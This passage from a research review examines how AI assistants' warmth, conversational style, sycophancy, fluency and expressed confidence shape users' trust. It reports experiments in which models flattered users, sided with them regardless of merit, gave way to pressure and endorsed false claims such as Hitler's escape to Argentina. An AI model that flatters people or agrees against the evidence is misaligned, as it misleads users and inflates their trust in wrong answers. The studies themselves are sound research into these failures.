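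When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (a coefficient of 0.72 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise have accepted half of the wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of them. The effect was nearly as large for right answers (0.66, p = 0.057), and the gap between the two estimates is tiny compared with the uncertainty in each, though Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was significant.

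The results therefore don't show that warmth makes people especially likely to accept errors. A simpler reading is that it makes them somewhat readier to accept any answer, which would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance without improving resolution. Even this is uncertain, because the effect of warmth on acceptance was smaller and not significant (0.47, p = 0.077) when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions participants got right.

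Warmth also didn't detectably change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. That depended mostly on the person: 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

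The team suggests that warmth affects people without their noticing, by swaying which source they believe when sources conflict. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those seven counted it against the chatbot. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and people may fail to mention an influence for many reasons.

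A second experiment by the same team, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), had a different result. The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

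Participants then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again. The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. Its explanations were either general or contextualised with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. It made the same arguments in every version.

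| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. When explanations were general, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points after adjustment for differences between participants (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3). When explanations were contextualised, warmth increased the fall by 4.0 points, though this could be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth had almost no effect on the fall in confidence. It also made no detectable difference to participants' trust in the assistant or to how many changed their decision.

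Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant look less competent, or that praise and personal references may have looked like sales techniques, but they didn't test either idea. They also found that each cue weakened persuasion alone but not in combination. Their sample was a little too small to detect effects of this size reliably, so this odd pattern needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Because the budget decision had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much.

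The assistant's role also differed between the two experiments. In one, it supplied checkable facts and was the first source people saw, while in the other it contradicted experts on a decision with no real consequences. In both, participants rated even the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth (4.8 and 4.5 out of 7, against 5.7 and 5.4 for the warm versions), so the researchers were comparing a fairly friendly assistant with a friendlier one. If going from medium to maximal warmth adds little trust, as Kadambi and colleagues found, one would expect small and inconsistent effects.

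Earlier findings were mixed too. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and a 2025 study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

### Conversation, voice and "I"

An assistant can be conversational without being especially kind. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on conversational style by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set, received false information in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others, and rated the assistant's credibility.

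Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This held even for absurd claims, such as that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy. The researchers think a conversational manner weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored because it deals with the user's own question. Some participants could check the information, and those who did became more sceptical.

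This experiment gives more direct evidence of misplaced trust than the flood experiment because the information was false. But the assistant never gave correct information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also helps people accept good health advice. If it does, the style raises trust in both correct and incorrect advice, and its net effect depends on how often the assistant is right. McVerry reports no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether participants came to believe the false information or only doubted it slightly less.

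In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), Cohn, Cooper and colleagues showed 1,530 American adults responses from a simulated language model. The model either replied in text alone or also spoke, and it called itself either "I" or "The system". Participants rated the responses as more accurate when they were also spoken, but saying "I" had no consistent effect across the experiment.

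Adding a voice to a written answer raises trust but can't make the answer more accurate. The result for "I" suggests that not every humanlike feature affects trust. Researchers call both features "anthropomorphic", which is a reason to be careful with the word. A company that replaced "I" with "the system" to reduce over-trust might achieve very little, while adding a voice to the same product could increase over-trust.

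The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older groups did and rated its answers as less accurate. The effects of voice and "I" did not differ detectably between generations. People aged 58 to 78 were more likely to say they would check information about medicines and illnesses, while the youngest group was more likely to say they would check cooking advice.

### Whether warmth predicts accuracy

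Ibrahim and colleagues found that training existing models to sound warmer made them less accurate, so the extra trust people place in warm assistants may be misplaced. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from Llama-8b, a small model from Meta, to GPT-4o itself.

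The researchers compared each original model with its warm version on four tests. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjustment for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test.

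The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief with the question, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. For someone who simply asks for a fact, the average of 7.4 points is a fairer figure than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract and repeated in press coverage.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a model asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original version replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported the escape story.

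Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the association from human language. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to stay on good terms, so warm text may also tend to avoid contradiction. The researchers also raise the possibility that the people who rate answers during training reward warmth over correctness. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model. A developer who ran only those tests might miss the problem.

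This could make warmth a misleading cue, because people would trust a model more as it became less accurate. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 15 of 100 questions wrong, and its user accepts 80% of its answers, right or wrong, including 12 of the wrong ones. If warmth training adds 7.4 errors, and a warm manner doubles the odds of acceptance as it did for wrong answers in the search experiment, the user accepts about 20 wrong answers. About three-quarters of the increase comes from the extra errors, so the user would be worse off even if warmth didn't affect their trust.

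Even if warmer models make more errors, users can't judge much about an individual answer from its tone, because an assistant can sound equally cheerful whether it is right or wrong. At most, tone could help someone choose between assistants, and only if the link between warmth and errors holds for the products on sale.

### Warmth or retraining?

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate whatever the style of the training text. To test whether this explained their results, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, which suggested that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, had made the warm models less accurate. They acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may differ in other ways.

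Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

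| Test | Original model | Retrained, tone unchanged | Retrained to be warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% right | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% right | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam | 64% right | 59% | 59% |

On these tests, retraining lowered accuracy by about the same amount with or without warmth. Shi and colleagues argue that the drop comes mainly from a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

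The two papers conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and all their retrained models were small. Ibrahim and colleagues tried the cold style on three models, but not on Llama-8b, the only model both teams retrained. Retraining itself may account for the losses in small models, while warmth may matter more in larger ones. Testing this would require retraining the larger models on the same conversations without changing their tone.

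Shi and colleagues also found that warmth itself can make models more likely to contradict, under pressure, what they otherwise treat as true. When they trained models on material closer to the tests, warm versions kept nearly all of their accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical questions, but their scores on a test for such contradictions fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions that learned to match their tone to the subject did better on this test in all three model families.

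Instructing a model to be warm can also reduce accuracy, though less predictably. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a prompt to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. A prompt to be warm only on emotional matters avoided the loss. With Llama-8b, the first prompt halved the medical reasoning score but raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer instructions also led the model to reason more carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses from prompts than from fine-tuning.

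### What this means for current assistants

The models that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained date from 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. Companies also use more elaborate training than a single round of fine-tuning on rewritten chats, and can reward accuracy and warmth together. The study compared each model with a modified copy of itself, so it doesn't show that the friendliest assistant on the market is the least accurate, or that a company's newer, friendlier model is worse than its older one. The results apply most directly to small developers who adapt an existing model for companionship or counselling, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect many to do.

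More recent models still have trouble combining honesty with kindness. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations with users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted. An AI judge gave each model separate scores for sticking to the evidence and for acknowledging the user's feelings appropriately. The models tended to give way under pressure, and they often became cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first.

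Warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict. In one of the researchers' examples, a team leader is frustrated by a colleague's missed deadline and suspects sabotage. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and still says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A reply that ignores the frustration could also get the facts wrong, so users wouldn't be better calibrated if they distrusted every sympathetic answer and believed every blunt one.

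## Praise and agreement

An assistant's friendliness is separate from whether it agrees with its users. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its users at the expense of accuracy or balance. The term covers at least three behaviours: complimenting the user, adopting the user's opinion on a question with no settled answer, and endorsing a factual error. These can occur separately. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an assistant that replies "Great guess, but it's Canberra" compliments the user while correcting the error, whereas a plain "Yes" only endorses it.

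Experiments often use "sycophancy" to mean different behaviours. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some studies measure agreement with false claims, while others measure support for users' political views or for what they did in a personal conflict. Results that seem to contradict each other may therefore be about different behaviours.

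Researchers have studied excessive praise less than agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly models praised a user with how much praise the user's contribution deserved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 praised too much in 15.1% of replies and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. Claude did so in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% about chemistry. Users therefore get most of this excessive praise on subjects that have no answer key to show it is undeserved.

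Experiments on flattery by machines predate language models. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic comments. Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise this and later work as showing that praise from a computer affects people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere. With about 14 people in each group, the 1997 experiment could detect only large effects. It also tested praise for the user's performance, not agreement with the user's beliefs.

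### Agreement about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, the largest set of experiments on agreement and trust. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum.

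In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the chatbot's two versions in a preprint with the same title. Both were GPT-4o with added instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The agreeable version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

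Participants then rated the assistant on two kinds of trust. Performance trust is belief in its capability, measured by items such as "dependable" and "meticulous". Moral trust is belief in its integrity, measured by items such as "truthful" and "has goodwill". The table shows how many points higher participants rated the agreeable version, on scales that run up to 7.

| Rating | Written dispute, tone varied | Written dispute, AI or human label | Live chat |
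|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

In the live chat, performance trust was 8% higher, moral trust 9% higher and intention to return 13% stronger after one conversation with the agreeable version than after one with the disapproving version. The effect on participants' view of the conflict was more than twice as large as the effect on trust. A person can therefore adopt an assistant's verdict without coming to trust the assistant much more.

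Each chatbot's instructions fixed its verdict before the participant typed anything, so neither verdict contained information about who was at fault. Both chatbots therefore deserved equally little trust as judges of a quarrel. Participants could not see this, and they described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. Replacing a warm, human-like tone with a neutral, machine-like one did not detectably change how far agreement swayed people's view of the dispute. Labelling the reply as AI-written reduced participants' trust in it (by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 points for moral trust), but agreement influenced their judgement just as much. The label made people more sceptical of approving and disapproving replies alike, so it did not improve resolution.

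### Gaining trust by agreeing or losing it by disagreeing

These experiments can't show whether agreement raised trust or disapproval lowered it, because the comparison version always disapproved. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to an answer because it included a model with no special instructions. The researchers made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. Each of 200 participants talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

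Disagreement lowered trust in this experiment. Participants gave the accuracy-first version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default. The two sycophantic versions agreed more than the default but did not earn significantly more trust. The default was already fairly agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, it matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

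The versions differed greatly in accuracy under pressure. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure. Participants were discussing opinions and never saw these results, so this doesn't show that they preferred errors. They trusted the version most reliable under pressure less than the default because nothing in the conversation revealed its reliability.

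Participants may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner. They rated it about 0.8 points less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it.

### Compliments that make agreement look false

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement independently. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant always began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either took the participant's side or continued to present both sides. It also either complimented the participant ("That's an excellent point!") or kept to a neutral, professional style.

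Participants rated how authentic the assistant seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Took the participant's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A complimentary assistant seemed less authentic when it took the participant's side, while a neutral one seemed more authentic. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. Another, who had talked to the neutral, agreeing version, attributed its agreement to his own arguments, saying "I think I was making good points".

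Sun and Wang conclude that combining compliments with a change of position lowers trust, while neutral agreement raises it. But the significant result was for how authentic the assistant seemed, and the effect on trust was indirect. Participants who found the assistant more authentic also trusted it more, which accounted for a difference of only about 0.16 points in trust in its competence. Compliments also had an opposite effect by making the assistant seem more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust. The two assistants differed only slightly in tone, with participants rating the complimentary one 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

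In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, agreement raised moral trust less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral, though the estimate was imprecise. If this pattern is real, an assistant that agrees in a businesslike tone may be more likely to mislead people than an effusive one, because its agreement looks like an independent opinion. Removing the compliments from a sycophantic assistant might then increase misplaced trust.

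### Agreement with wrong answers

Users can at least find out when an assistant gets a factual question wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants answered each question, consulted a chatbot (optional after the first question) and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version that Carro had instructed to agree with whatever they said. After each question, half of each group learned the correct answer.

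With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 participants used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions. With the agreeing version, only 29 of 50 did. Even 29 probably overstates their reliance, because participants could follow a chatbot that repeated their own answer just by keeping that answer.

Participants who used the agreeing version reported significantly less trust afterwards only if they had learned the correct answers. Among the others, the change could easily have been due to chance. This suggests that people withdraw trust when they see the error, although the two subgroups behaved similarly. Of the 25 who learned the answers, 13 followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of the 25 who did not. Fifteen of those 16 had detected the problem without seeing any correct answers. They said that the chatbot's responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 of them said this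 was because it kept agreeing with them.

Carro's chatbot exaggerated its agreement, which made the agreement easier to notice than in an ordinary product. She also rejected 70 of 170 participants, either because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the agreeing chatbot had given them an accurate answer instead of an agreeable one. The results therefore apply to nearly constant agreement. Low trust in such a chatbot is well calibrated, since a person learns nothing from hearing their own guess repeated.

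### Does agreement work only when it looks sincere?

Most of these findings would make sense if agreement raises trust when it seems sincere and the user can't check it, but lowers trust when the user can see the error or the motive. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues used personal conflicts, which had no answer that participants could look up, and agreement raised trust. Carro's participants reported less trust after seeing the correct answers. In Sun and Wang's study, the assistant that complimented users seemed insincere when it also took their side.

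In two of the studies in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), a total of 586 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Readers who thought it was flattering the user or trying hard to please trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34). Trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically it seemed to agree (−0.01 and 0.02), and readers who found it more enthusiastic trusted it slightly more (0.24 and 0.25). People seem to object more to visible ingratiation than to agreement. But people reading someone else's conversation may notice ingratiation more easily than the person receiving it, and these correlations can't show what caused the distrust.

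Some evidence fits the explanation less well. The flattery in Fogg and Nass's experiment worked on people who knew it was insincere. They may have enjoyed the praise and liked the computer for it without believing what it said, but that is a guess. Outside the laboratory, people who notice sycophancy don't always complain about trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and found that about 1.3% reported a problem with trust, while about 10% expressed positive feelings about the behaviour. People who post about an assistant are not a representative sample, and many who lost trust may not have mentioned it.

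None of these experiments varied both how sincere the agreement seemed and whether people could check it. Carro came closest by controlling who saw the correct answers, but she had only 25 people in each subgroup and tested only one very obvious kind of agreement. The explanation is plausible, and a larger experiment could test it by varying both whether the agreement is subtle or obvious and whether people see the correct answers.

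Whether someone can check an answer also depends on what they know. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. An expert might have noticed the same errors and trusted the assistant less.

### Why agreement can create certainty without knowledge

People have good reason to become more confident when a second opinion matches their own, provided that opinion is independent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes what happens when it isn't. The paper assumes a perfectly logical user who has no wish to be proved right. The user's only mistake is to treat the assistant's replies as evidence about the world, when the assistant has chosen them to fit what the user said.

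The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. For a yes-or-no question, it says:

new odds of being right = old odds × (chance of agreement if the user is right ÷ chance of agreement if the user is wrong)

Suppose a woman is 60% sure of her answer, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. She assumes that the assistant forms its own view and is right 80% of the time, so it would agree with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When it agrees, her odds rise fourfold to 6 to 1, which makes her 86% sure. She then rephrases the question, the assistant agrees again, and she counts this as fresh evidence. Her odds rise to 24 to 1, which makes her 96% sure.

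If the assistant agrees with everything, its agreement is equally likely whether she is right or wrong. The correct multiplier is 1, so she should still be 60% sure after both replies. Among 100 people in her position, all would be 96% sure and about 40 would be wrong. Counting the second reply as new evidence would be a mistake even with an honest assistant, because a model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again when the user rephrases it.

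Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version for users who get examples instead of a yes or no. When an assistant picks examples to fit each user's current guess, the average belief across many users does not change, but each user becomes surer of their initial guess.

An experiment tested this with 557 people and a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three must be even. After each guess, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by 2". For them, 8-10-12 seems to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 shows it is wrong.

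| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of its users failed to find the rule, yet on average they became more confident. Users who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because seven in ten of them still had the wrong answer.

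Every sequence the chatbot gave was a true example of the rule, so a user who checked each reply for errors would have found none. The harm came from what the chatbot left out. Praise seems to have mattered less. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically but had no instructions about choosing sequences. That group's discovery rate was 11.8%, no lower than with the default chatbot.

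The experiment measured people's confidence in their own guesses, but the same mistake can inflate trust in the assistant. Without an outside source to check against, a user may judge an assistant by how often it matches what they already believe. Someone who answers 60% of questions correctly would give a perfect score to an assistant that always agrees with them, although it too is right only 60% of the time.

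### Do users allow for agreement?

People who expect an assistant to agree with them can discount its agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that many do. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

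Even the ordinary chatbot supported the side the user leaned towards in 62% of the considerations it raised. The gap between people leaning in opposite directions still shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, though it should have grown if they had taken these considerations at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

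With the more sycophantic chatbot, which gave 77% of its considerations on the user's side, the gap was about the same size as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have learned to allow for the usual amount of agreement but not for more than that. The gap shrank more among people who used AI at least weekly, which supports this explanation. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra agreement does not increase trust.

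This result limits how widely the analysis by Batista and Griffiths applies, but it doesn't refute it. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user, so users heard arguments they might not have thought of. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle offered no such arguments. Few of the 30 decisions resembled a quarrel with a friend, in which people badly want to hear that they were right. The harm from agreement may depend mainly on whether the assistant also mentions the other side. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

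Users who discount an assistant's agreement because it agrees too readily should also give its disagreement more weight. Suppose an assistant agrees with 95% of a user's right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A user who is 60% sure of an answer should become 63% sure if the assistant agrees, but only 33% sure if it disagrees, because it is three times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one. A user who trusts the assistant less whenever it disagrees will therefore discount its most informative responses.

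## Fluency, length and stated confidence

People also judge an answer by how well it reads, how much detail it gives and how sure it sounds. A cue is any feature people use to judge whether an answer is reliable, and its validity is how well it predicts that the answer is right. A cue can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is valid. Otherwise, it can only raise or lower their trust in every answer.

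### Why well-written answers seem true

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth. People are somewhat more likely to believe a statement in clear print than the same one in a hard-to-read colour, and more likely to believe a statement they have seen before.

Fluency is often a reasonable guide to whether a person knows a subject. Someone who explains a tax rule smoothly and in detail has usually studied it, because consistent details are hard to invent on the spot. People who don't know an answer tend to hesitate, and those who bluff may lose their reputation. But a language model can write a smooth, detailed paragraph on almost any subject, whether or not its answer is right.

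A good explanation can reveal little about whether an answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and separately why the wrong answer was correct. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

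The researchers asked ChatGPT for wrong explanations, so these ratings don't measure how often it makes mistakes unprompted. They also used questions that most people get wrong. Readers who know a subject might spot a bad explanation more easily, but people mostly consult an assistant about things they don't know.

### What models know and what users think they know

A model may have information about its own reliability that its answers don't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with users' confidence in the models' answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In a UC Irvine summary (2025), Steyvers describes a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

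A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text. Users normally don't see these probabilities, but the researchers used them to measure the model's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

Steyvers and colleagues defined two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely users' confidence in the model's answers matches its accuracy and how closely the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and See's terms, the second gap concerns resolution.

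To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

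In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

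Users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. Users also overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, users' calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

The study's design partly explains the overestimate. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who reasonably expected a model's usual accuracy would have been too confident. The design doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because users could have rated wrong answers lower than right ones whatever the models' average accuracy.

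Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model is. Companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Longer explanations

The researchers varied the length and expressed confidence of the explanations they showed to another 179 people. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

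Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it raised their confidence in both about equally. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference.

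A long explanation can still help someone who checks its claims, since it contains more to check. These participants seem to have used length itself as evidence, which takes much less effort than checking.

### Expressions of doubt

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. People relied on none of the answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" but on 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

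In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in answers worded as "not sure", more confident in those worded as "somewhat sure" and most confident in those worded as "sure". To estimate the effect of wording that always matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, such as an "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed in these cases. No participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, so the result is a simulation based on real ratings.

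Even with matched wording, participants did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They had learned which answers to doubt but didn't know what to choose instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up or ask an expert.

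An early experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers, half of them wrong, based on real responses from Microsoft's AI search engine. In one group, half of the answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in another, the doubt was impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

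Participants who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt got 64% of the questions right, compared with 73% for those who saw doubt expressed in the first person. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, at 74%, which is unsurprising because the AI was right no more than half the time.

The researchers randomly chose which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. An exploratory analysis shows how it affected right and wrong answers separately.

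| Wording | Right answers accepted, without doubt → with doubt | Wrong answers accepted, without doubt → with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |

Stated doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more percentage points than acceptance of right answers, but it didn't necessarily make people more discerning. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so a small shift in trust changes that percentage less. First-person doubt reduced the odds of acceptance by about 30% for both right and wrong answers, while impersonal doubt reduced them more for right answers.

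Whether random doubt helps therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If these figures held for other assistants, first-person doubt would increase the number of good decisions only when the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time, and impersonal doubt only when it was right less than about 57% of the time. Adding either kind at random to the answers of an assistant that is right 90% of the time would lead to fewer good decisions.

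Expressed doubt encouraged people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. This group was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for people who saw no doubt).

Expressing some doubt may even make a model more trusted. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. If that result holds up, a company could increase trust in its model by adding mild hedges, without making the answers more accurate.

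### Explanations and sources

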